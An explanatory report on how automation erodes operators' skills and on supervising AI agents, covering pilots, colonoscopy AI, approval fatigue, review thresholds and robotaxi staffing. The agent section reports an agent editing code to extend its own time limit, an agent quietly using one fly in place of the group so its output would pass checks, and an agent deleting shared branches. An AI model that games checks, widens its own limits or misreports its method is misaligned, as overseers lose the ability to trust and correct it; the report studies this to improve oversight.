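National crash data have the same gap. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. Among cars and other light vehicles, the share of crashes with no safety driver aboard rose from 5% in 2021 to 89% in the first half of 2025. Companies were running far more driverless vehicles by then, so the rise doesn't mean that removing the drivers caused the crashes. NHTSA's percentages also imply that in roughly 90 crashes, a safety driver had deliberately switched the system off shortly before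 the impact. In one case, the operator took over and reversed away from a car that was backing towards the vehicle, but the car kept coming and hit it. The data do not show how many of these interventions came too late, made matters worse or reduced the damage.

According to its report to NHTSA, Avride has records of near misses and of disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving, but the report gives no totals. Totals alone would not show how many crashes the operators prevented, because a cautious operator often takes over when the car would have coped. To estimate that number, Avride would have to simulate each takeover and work out what the car and the other road users would have done if the operator had not intervened.

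## Keeping the skill to take over

Having enough time does not help an operator who can no longer do the job. When a machine fails, the person supervising it may not have operated it themselves for months.

Bainbridge separated three things that an operator needs in a takeover, and they decay in different ways:

- **Hand skills** are the ability to control the process smoothly. An experienced operator changes a setting with a few well-judged movements, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around its target. Someone who has only watched for a long time may be a beginner again, unable to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.
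- **Diagnostic reasoning** is the ability to work out what has gone wrong. It depends on knowledge of how the process behaves, which also fades without use.
- **Knowledge of the current state** covers such things as which valves are open and which tank is nearly full. It goes out of date within hours or minutes, however expert the operator is.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

Manual skills seem to last longer than diagnostic reasoning. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and two colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

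Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of their work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Even so, when the 16 pilots flew the arrival by hand, they strayed from only 1 of 96 assigned courses. They were more than 10 knots off the assigned speed in 19% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

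The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 made no significant error. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles (3.7 km) or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots could still operate the old radio navigation equipment, but they lost track of where the aircraft was and what came next.

The researchers then secretly disabled the system that reports instrument failures and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot said aloud that something was wrong, but they often could not work out what the failure meant. When the altimeter gave a false reading, five of the 16 did not check it against another one, and all five drifted off their altitude. In another test, every airspeed reading was false, much as on Air France Flight 447. Fifteen pilots let the aircraft come close enough to a stall to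 trigger the warning, eight of them at least four times.

Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier in their careers, so some may never have been good at diagnosis. The co-pilot was working for the researchers and gave no advice, whereas a real co-pilot might have spotted the false reading. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session triggered more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that diagnostic skill fades in pilots who stop following what the automation is doing, though these pilots may have been less attentive in general.

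A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), measured manual flying skills more finely. In it, 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline flew an approach without autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots followed the ideal path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Short-haul pilots had made about 16 landings in the previous month and long-haul pilots two to four, although the long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours and the short-haul first officers about 3,400. The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A320 and A340. In *Stirring the Pot* (2018), Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar acknowledge that the difference in aircraft could explain part of the gap, although Airbus designed the two to handle alike.

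These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, because a pilot's flying can become less precise long before it becomes dangerous. Less precise flying may still fall below an acceptable level. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation and found their performance below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate.

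### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

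| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points on days without AI is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). But the study was observational and compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they carried out almost twice as many of these examinations as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the adjustment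 could not correct for unrecorded differences. Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which can happen simply because a more ordinary quarter tends to follow an unusually good one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

The figure for days with AI also suggests that something else was affecting the results. In a randomised trial, this software had raised detection by about a fifth, so if nothing else had changed, the doctors should have found adenomas in about 34% of patients on those days. They found them in 25.3%. A change in patients or workload would lower detection with or without AI. So would a general loss of skill, but doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, especially while still working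 without AI about half the time. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and extra practice would do little to fix that.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The margin of error allows for a small decline, but not one as large as in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between working with and without it, so the Polish effect might be real but temporary.

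*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year, single-centre study by Okumura and colleagues, did include doctors who worked both with and without AI over the same period. Their detection rate without AI did not decline. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that the research team included developers of the software. The three studies make lasting harm to experienced doctors look unlikely, but they don't rule out a lapse in attention on days when the AI is off.

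### Skills that people never learn

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack that experience. Programmers and writers who use AI from the start are in a similar position to those later operators, and several recent experiments have tested what they learn.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a task with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with AI scored about 0.74 standard deviations lower on a later test without it, and had not saved a significant amount of time. Developers who left the coding or debugging to the AI scored lowest, but they chose to work that way, so they may have been weaker to begin with.

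*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who used AI with 26 who did not. The AI group scored higher on the coding task (89% compared with 69%) but did worse on quizzes about the work, both immediately and 48 hours later. By then, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of the others. A programmer who remembers nothing of a program will need longer to find a fault in it, although a recall quiz does not measure how well someone reviews code.

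How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 secondary-school students. Access to GPT-4 improved their performance in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their marks in a later exam without it by 17%. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions had no detectable loss in the exam. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles improved less when AI help was cheap than when they had none, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

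AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used it asked it to explain things. Those who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays at first, but had no such advantage when they wrote without it a week later. Only about seven students did this, so the result is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the findings on developers and schoolchildren.

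These results all measure performance, which is a better guide than people's own impressions. In the same experiment, students who had not used AI overestimated how much it would have raised their scores. *Agentic Education* (2026) reports that 27 people learning to use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became more confident that they could deal with an agent that had gone off track. Their average rating rose from 3.04 to 3.67 out of 5, but this doesn't show whether they became better at intervening. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents itself wears down the skills that oversight requires.

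### Why reliable systems need more training

Every real failure gives the operator some practice. A more reliable system fails less often, so the employer has to provide more of the practice. This is why Bainbridge thought the operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training.

Suppose that an operator needs 12 takeovers a year, real or simulated, to stay competent. If the automation fails ten times a year, the operator handles 100 real failures in ten years and needs only 20 practice sessions. If it fails once in ten years, the operator needs 119 sessions to prepare for a single failure. At $1,000 each, those sessions cost the employer $119,000. If they raise the operator's chance of handling the failure from 50% to 80%, they are worth the money only when the failure would cost more than about $400,000. An airliner crash costs far more than that, but many office errors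 cost far less.

The two usual ways to provide practice are simulators and scheduled manual work:

| | Simulator sessions | Scheduled manual work |
|---|---|---|
| Hand skills | Preserved if the simulator responds realistically | Preserved, mostly for normal conditions |
| Diagnostic reasoning | Practice on known faults and general methods | Little practice, because faults are rare |
| Knowledge of the current state | None | Up to date while the operator has control |

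According to Bainbridge, a simple simulator can teach operators how a process generally behaves, but teaching them to react quickly and accurately requires an expensive, realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem.

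Practising a few familiar failures may not prepare operators for new ones. Seven of the 16 pilots in the 747 simulator said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other nine. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Casner and colleagues suggest this is because airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn to handle those but not to diagnose a new one.

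Operators can work manually with little loss of performance when they do the job about as well as the machine. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift. For long-haul pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann proposed extra training or more frequent moves between long-haul and short-haul flying. To match short-haul pilots' practice, long-haul pilots would need about 13 more landings a month, which would take a little over two hours in a simulator at ten minutes per approach.

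Turning off an AI for practice does more harm when the AI improves results more. In the Norwegian study, inexperienced doctors found a polyp in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If they switched it off for one examination in ten to stay in practice, they would miss a polyp in about eight more patients per 1,000. Experienced doctors did not measurably improve with the AI, so they could practise without it with no apparent harm to patients.

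The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that employers require regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Aviation is a less reassuring model than this implies. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues surveyed, five did not practise flying without the autopilot, even with other automation left on. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use*, a US government audit, found that the FAA could not readily determine how often airline pilots fly by hand, although the agency estimated that automation is in use for 90% of flight time.

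### Skills that operators can afford to lose

People have always stopped learning skills that machines made unnecessary, and preserving them all would be wasteful. McKenney observes in *Maintaining basic skills while managing change* that pilots now regard some skills they once thought typical as "basic or reversionary". An operator can safely lose a skill if nobody will need it when the machine fails. For example, Bainbridge recommends that a process shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. Its operators then don't need to know how to stabilise it by hand.

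The pilots' worst errors came from losing track of the aircraft's position and the next step in the procedure. They need to know both to notice when the flight computer is taking them the wrong way, so these are the skills to maintain. Navigating by radio beacon is less important to maintain, even though none of the 16 pilots still practised it, because an airline could install a second flight computer as a backup.

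The objection is strongest when the machine improves results and is almost always available. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Suppose that AI adds four percentage points to detection when it is on, and that relying on it costs doctors six points when it is off. Patients as a whole are better off as long as the AI is off for less than 40% of examinations, because

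$$0.6 \times 4 = 0.4 \times 6$$

A hospital that could keep the AI running almost all the time could therefore accept some loss in its doctors' ability to work without it. The hospital would still have to check that the doctors could catch growths the AI missed, because a doctor who has stopped searching independently will miss them too.

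## Supervising AI agents that act through software

Colonoscopy software only marks spots on a screen, and the doctor does the rest of the procedure. An AI agent chooses and carries out actions itself, so its supervisor has to catch mistakes in actions they did not choose and may never have seen.

### From a goal to an action

The user gives the agent a goal in ordinary language. A language model interprets the goal and breaks it into steps, and software carries them out by running commands, editing files or using websites. The model reads the results and revises the plan, often many times, before the agent delivers its output. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". The agent also chooses how to do the work, so users delegate those decisions to it.

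Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The command was technically correct, but the agent had misinterpreted the goal.

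An agent can also make mistakes while carrying out a plan. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, an agent that the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene at four points:

| Point | What the person does | What this can catch | What it misses |
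|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Sets limits and gives instructions | Failures the person has foreseen | Failures nobody foresaw |
| Before a step | Approves or refuses a plan or command | A dangerous command that has not yet run | Harm from several steps that each look safe; anything approved unread |
| During the run | Watches and interrupts | An agent that is stuck or drifting from the goal | Very fast actions; errors that look like normal progress |
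| After the run | Checks the output and the record of actions | Wrong methods behind plausible results | Damage that nobody can undo |

Limits set beforehand work even when nobody is paying attention. An agent with no access to a shared server, for example, cannot delete the branches there. But someone has to adjust the limits whenever the agent needs a new capability. Instructions involve a similar trade-off, since a short request leaves the agent more room to make wrong assumptions, while a very detailed one can take so much effort that the user gains little by delegating. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that software developers began their oversight by configuring the agent before the first prompt and continued it as they worked out a plan with the agent. The developers did little monitoring while the agent was working.

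Watching an agent live is hard because it may act faster than a person can read. A well-chosen display helps. At a laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, a researcher checks an analysis of walking fruit flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. These legs alternate as a fly walks, so if the two lines rise and fall together, he can see at a glance that the analysis has gone wrong. But if the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one, every label may shift by one video frame, and the plot will still look normal.

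A human supervisor may have more time to catch an agent's error than the agent's speed suggests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the 88 runs from its main source, the error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In a 100-step run, that would mean an error at step 18 and a visible failure at step 85. In 72% of all 95 runs, the record contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

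No people took part in these runs, so it is unknown whether a person would have acted on it. An AI model analyzed the runs, and nobody reran the tasks to check the results. By its analysis, human review could have reached the error in only about a third of the runs, and returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95. It classified 56 others as having a fault in something like the plan or the task description, which the agent would have repeated. Someone who interrupts an agent therefore often has to correct its plan as well as undo its last few actions.

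Checking an agent's work afterwards removes the time pressure, but the record can be very long. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer. Asking the agent for a summary is quicker but less reliable, because a model's account of its reasoning can leave out what determined the result.

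In 2026, an OpenAI agent's activity went unnoticed for days, while in a test by the UK AI Security Institute that year, a human reviewer stopped a harmful change. A reviewer can be an effective safeguard, but only for changes they see. Neither case shows how often reviewers succeed.

### One fly in place of the group

Passi and Singh did part of their fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test how well agents do ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents on prepared tasks and then examines the outputs and records, rather than watching the agents continuously.

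In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates averages for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted margin, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong" after the researchers examined the agent's steps and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

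Suppose five flies slow down by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second when the light comes on, for an average of 3. An agent that uses only the third fly reports the correct average, but one that uses only the fifth reports 5. Even the correct average doesn't show how much the flies differ, which a scientist needs to know before drawing conclusions about flies in general.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions:

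- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret its intermediate steps as well as its output.
- **Control:** the user can restrict its tools, data and methods.
- **Timely intervention:** the user can stop or correct it before an error causes serious harm.

The researchers caught the shortcut because they knew the proper method and had a record of the agent's steps. A user with only the output file would have had no reason to object. Passi and Singh complain that companies tend to supply pause buttons and approval prompts, which let users intervene, while neglecting users' knowledge and their ability to observe the agent. Users need both to judge when to intervene.

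The laboratory was a favourable setting for finding such errors because the team's job was to test agents and it already knew the right answers. The fieldwork shows how an agent can fail without any outward sign, but not how often this happens. Passi and Singh also have not tested whether people catch more failures when all four conditions are met than when one is missing.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

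A high approval rate can be consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval, which come up less often than commands and are easier to relate to the goal. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how well they spot danger.

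For a controlled test, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The dangerous command never ran, even when the tester approved it.

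The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but even if developers protecting their own work rejected four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half.

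Many users had already found ways to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off altogether. An organisation that counts on its staff to approve every action may therefore have less oversight than it thinks.

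### Code that looks finished

Faulty code can be harder to notice than a dangerous command, which is at least visible in the request, because the code may look fine and pass its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* studied 36 people who used a coding agent on short programming tasks, some with silent defects. The participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%), although the instructions had warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

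Nearly everyone did some checking, but much of it could not have revealed the problem:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. In one task, the agent had to calculate a customer's balance, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. To think of that test, they had to ask what might be wrong with this particular program.

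Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Time was a better guide to success. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though part of the difference may be the time needed to make the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading. An employer who judged oversight by the number of clicks and messages could easily underrate the most careful reviewers.

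The 39% figure is specific to these defects. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and some participants said they put in less effort because nothing important was at stake.

### The case for experienced users

People who use agents every day may not need to examine every action, because they can learn which tasks the agent handles well and focus on the rest. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me*, 12 regular users of AI described checking less when the stakes were low or the agent had a good record.

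Anthropic published a study of AI agent use in February 2026, and its text appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Blockchain News, the study found that new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving each step and started stepping in when something looked wrong.

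The Decoder puts more weight on the freedom that experienced users give the agent, and reports that they do not intervene much more often. Even at the higher rate, users interrupt only about 9% of turns. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have improved and needed less intervention, or the staff may have been checking it less.

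None of these figures shows whether people interrupted at the right moments. A user might stop the agent to prevent serious damage or to change the colour of a button, and the data do not record errors that nobody noticed. People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, since those who had bad experiences may have given up earlier. Some users may have turned approvals off only because they found them annoying.

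In the experiment with silent defects, skill in Python, the language of the tasks, made a detectable difference to success, but experience with agents did not. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. These groups are small, but the pattern is plausible because a person needs to understand the work to think of a test that would expose a mistake. The case for selective supervision is therefore stronger for users who could do the task themselves than for users who only have long practice in directing agents.

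### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents gradually make their users worse at oversight. Users have to pursue their own goals while approving steps and trying to follow more output than they can read. They tire and turn to shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming the agent will do exactly what its plan describes. Because the agent does the work, users also get less of the practice that would help them recognise its mistakes.

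Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse, because companies often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, a company that treats approval as a sign of success will train its agents to produce more of it. The next users will then find mistakes harder to spot, approve more of them, and provide even less reliable feedback for training.

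Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests accumulated, but only within a single session, so a night's rest might have restored their attention. The evidence on skill loss is mixed, and the experiments did not follow people through months of supervising agents. The training loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential", and they base it on other people's research, not a new experiment.

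In *Looks Fine to Me*, however, oversight improved with practice, at least in the short term. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were about as likely to check as before, but more of their checks led them to recognise the defect. Some had come to suspect a trap, which they might not do at work. Still, practice can evidently improve oversight when people find out what they missed.

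Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often in the middle of a long plan. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. They also consider the objection that better explanations and records would solve the problem, and reply that tired people will not read them closely. The silent-defect experiment gives this some support because in five cases participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

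Researchers could test whether supervising agents does lasting harm to people's judgement by measuring how well they catch the same kinds of planted errors before and after several months of supervision, and comparing them with people who kept doing the work by hand. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to conclude that long runs of approvals make people less attentive, but not that supervising agents permanently damages their judgement.

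### How many outputs a person has to review

If people cannot check everything carefully, an organisation may want them to review only the outputs most likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculated how much review this would require. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers with confidence above a chosen threshold would go through automatically, and a person would review the rest.

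If *c* is the share of answers that go through automatically, *a* is the accuracy of those answers, and *h* is the accuracy of the human reviewers on the rest, the overall accuracy is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The test had to support an overall accuracy of at least 76% with 95% statistical confidence. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy alone but needed different amounts of review:

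| | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share sent to a person | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy of answers accepted automatically | 78% | 84% |
| Estimated overall accuracy | 82.8% | 85.6% |

The third row is calculated from the formula and the other figures. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so fewer mistakes went unreviewed. For 1,000 cases at 20 minutes per review, an organisation would need about 131 hours of human work with GPT-5.4 and 99 with Sonnet 5.

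The comparison depends partly on the accuracy target. Many systems state only a few confidence levels, so a small increase in the target can send many more answers to reviewers. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate without review, and Qwen's confidence predicted its errors better than MiniMax's did. But to reach the 76% target, reviewers had to check 61.9% of Qwen's answers, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's.

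The largest uncertainty is how accurate the human reviewers would be. Chatrath and colleagues tested no reviewers and assumed that they would be right 90% of the time. This may be too generous, because reviewers would receive the answers the AI was least confident about, which may be the hardest cases. GPT-5.4 would meet the target only if reviewers were right at least 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 would need 67.7%. If reviewers were right 75% of the time, about as often as the AI systems themselves, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target and GPT-5.4 would not. An organisation therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on these difficult cases before it can work out how many reviewers it needs.

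## Staffing, authority and legal responsibility

An organisation that has worked out how many operators it needs may still employ fewer, because the saving is immediate and any harm may take years to appear. Operators then have more systems to watch and less time for each. They may still be legally responsible when something goes wrong.

### How safety margins shrink

The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explained how ordinary cost-cutting can lead to an accident that nobody chose to risk. He described work as moving within three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. People keep trying small variations in how they do a job. Managers encourage the cheaper ones and staff prefer the easier ones, so work moves away from financial failure and overload and towards unsafe performance. Operators feel both pressures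 because, as Cook points out, they have to maintain output as well as prevent accidents.

Backup safeguards can hide this movement, because losing one of several has no visible effect and nobody learns how much the margin has shrunk. Suppose that a dangerous error occurs ten times a year and that three independent checks each catch 90% of errors. One error in 1,000 gets past all three, causing an accident about once in 100 years. If a manager removes one check, accidents happen about once in ten years. Even so, the manager has about a 61% chance of seeing five years without an accident, and may well conclude that the check was a waste of money. In *The Operations Gradient*, Brooker quotes a lecture in which Cook makes a similar point, that repeated success leads people to believe they have margin to spare.

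Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. People in different parts of the business had made decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking, each trying to do their job economically. None of them could see how their decisions combined. Perrow would look for an interaction that nobody could have foreseen, whereas Rasmussen saw steady commercial pressure that would probably have caused an accident eventually, even if the crew had closed the doors that day.

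He had little faith in simply adding safety margin, since people tend to use it up. Safety campaigns help, but only as long as managers keep them going. He preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them practise coping near it. Brooker doubts that people always use up extra margin, because roads have become much safer despite predictions that drivers would respond to safer cars by taking more risks.

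Rasmussen's model doesn't show how fast margins shrink or how close a given company is to an accident. He also based it partly on court reports on disasters, which leave out companies that cut costs and came to no harm. The model is better at explaining why a record without accidents doesn't prove that an organisation has enough operators.

### How many systems one operator can supervise

Companies can save a great deal by having each operator supervise more systems. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, studied this in the early 2000s for people controlling several robots. The number of systems one person can handle is the "fan-out", which a simple formula estimates:

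$$N = \frac{T_{\text{alone}}}{T_{\text{intervention}}} + 1$$

Here $T_{\text{alone}}$ is the time a system can run without help and $T_{\text{intervention}}$ is the time each intervention takes. If a system can run alone for 10 minutes and an intervention takes 1 minute, one operator can handle 10/1 + 1 = 11 systems. The eleventh system runs alone while the operator spends a minute on each of the other ten, and it needs help just as the operator becomes free.

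This works only if the systems take turns. With 11 systems the operator has no spare time at all, so any bunching of requests creates a queue:

| When the 11 systems need help | Average wait for the operator | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| In turn, at even intervals | None | None |
| At random | About 2 minutes | No fixed limit |
| All at once | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |

The figure for random requests comes from a standard queueing model in which running times and interventions vary around the same averages. In this model, a system waits for the operator about twice as long as the intervention takes. Whether this matters depends on what the system does while it waits. A warehouse robot can stand still for ten minutes, but a car that stops for that long at a junction blocks the road.

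The formula also assumes that operators lose no time switching between systems. If they need an extra minute to understand each new situation, interventions take 2 minutes and the fan-out falls from 11 to 6. The formula further assumes that a system can detect when it needs help, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will not request help.

*Advice, not control* (2026), published by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, puts the number of remote assistance agents on duty at any time in February 2026 at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, or one agent for about 43 cars. The agents answer questions that the cars send, and a car can accept or reject the answer. Because they do not watch the cars continuously, the agents are in the loop only for those questions, and nobody is on the loop for the rest of the drive.

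By the fan-out formula, if each request took an agent one minute, each car would have to go at least 42 minutes between requests for the staffing to be adequate. Some cars are always parked or charging, so the actual minimum is shorter. Outsiders cannot check whether Waymo meets it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's report on an investigation that began in February 2026, says that all seven companies questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo's fleet has also grown since then, to 4,488 vehicles by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

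### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests came in a "concentrated spike", and the backlog delayed the agents' answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service.

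SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the harm more fully in its summary of a public hearing the following March. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and emergency workers moved at least two themselves. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

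The fan-out formula fails here because the requests had a common cause. On an ordinary day, one car's difficulty has little to do with another's, so requests are spread out. During the power cut, hundreds of cars met the same problem within a short time. If 70 agents had been on duty, as in February, and all had worked only on San Francisco at one minute per request, they would have needed over 21 minutes to clear one request from each of 1,500 cars. A car could have needed help again at the next dark signal.

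Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Agents who handle each car as a separate case may not see that order. A queue therefore takes longer to clear than one would expect from the number of requests, and each waiting car can create new problems for the cars behind it.

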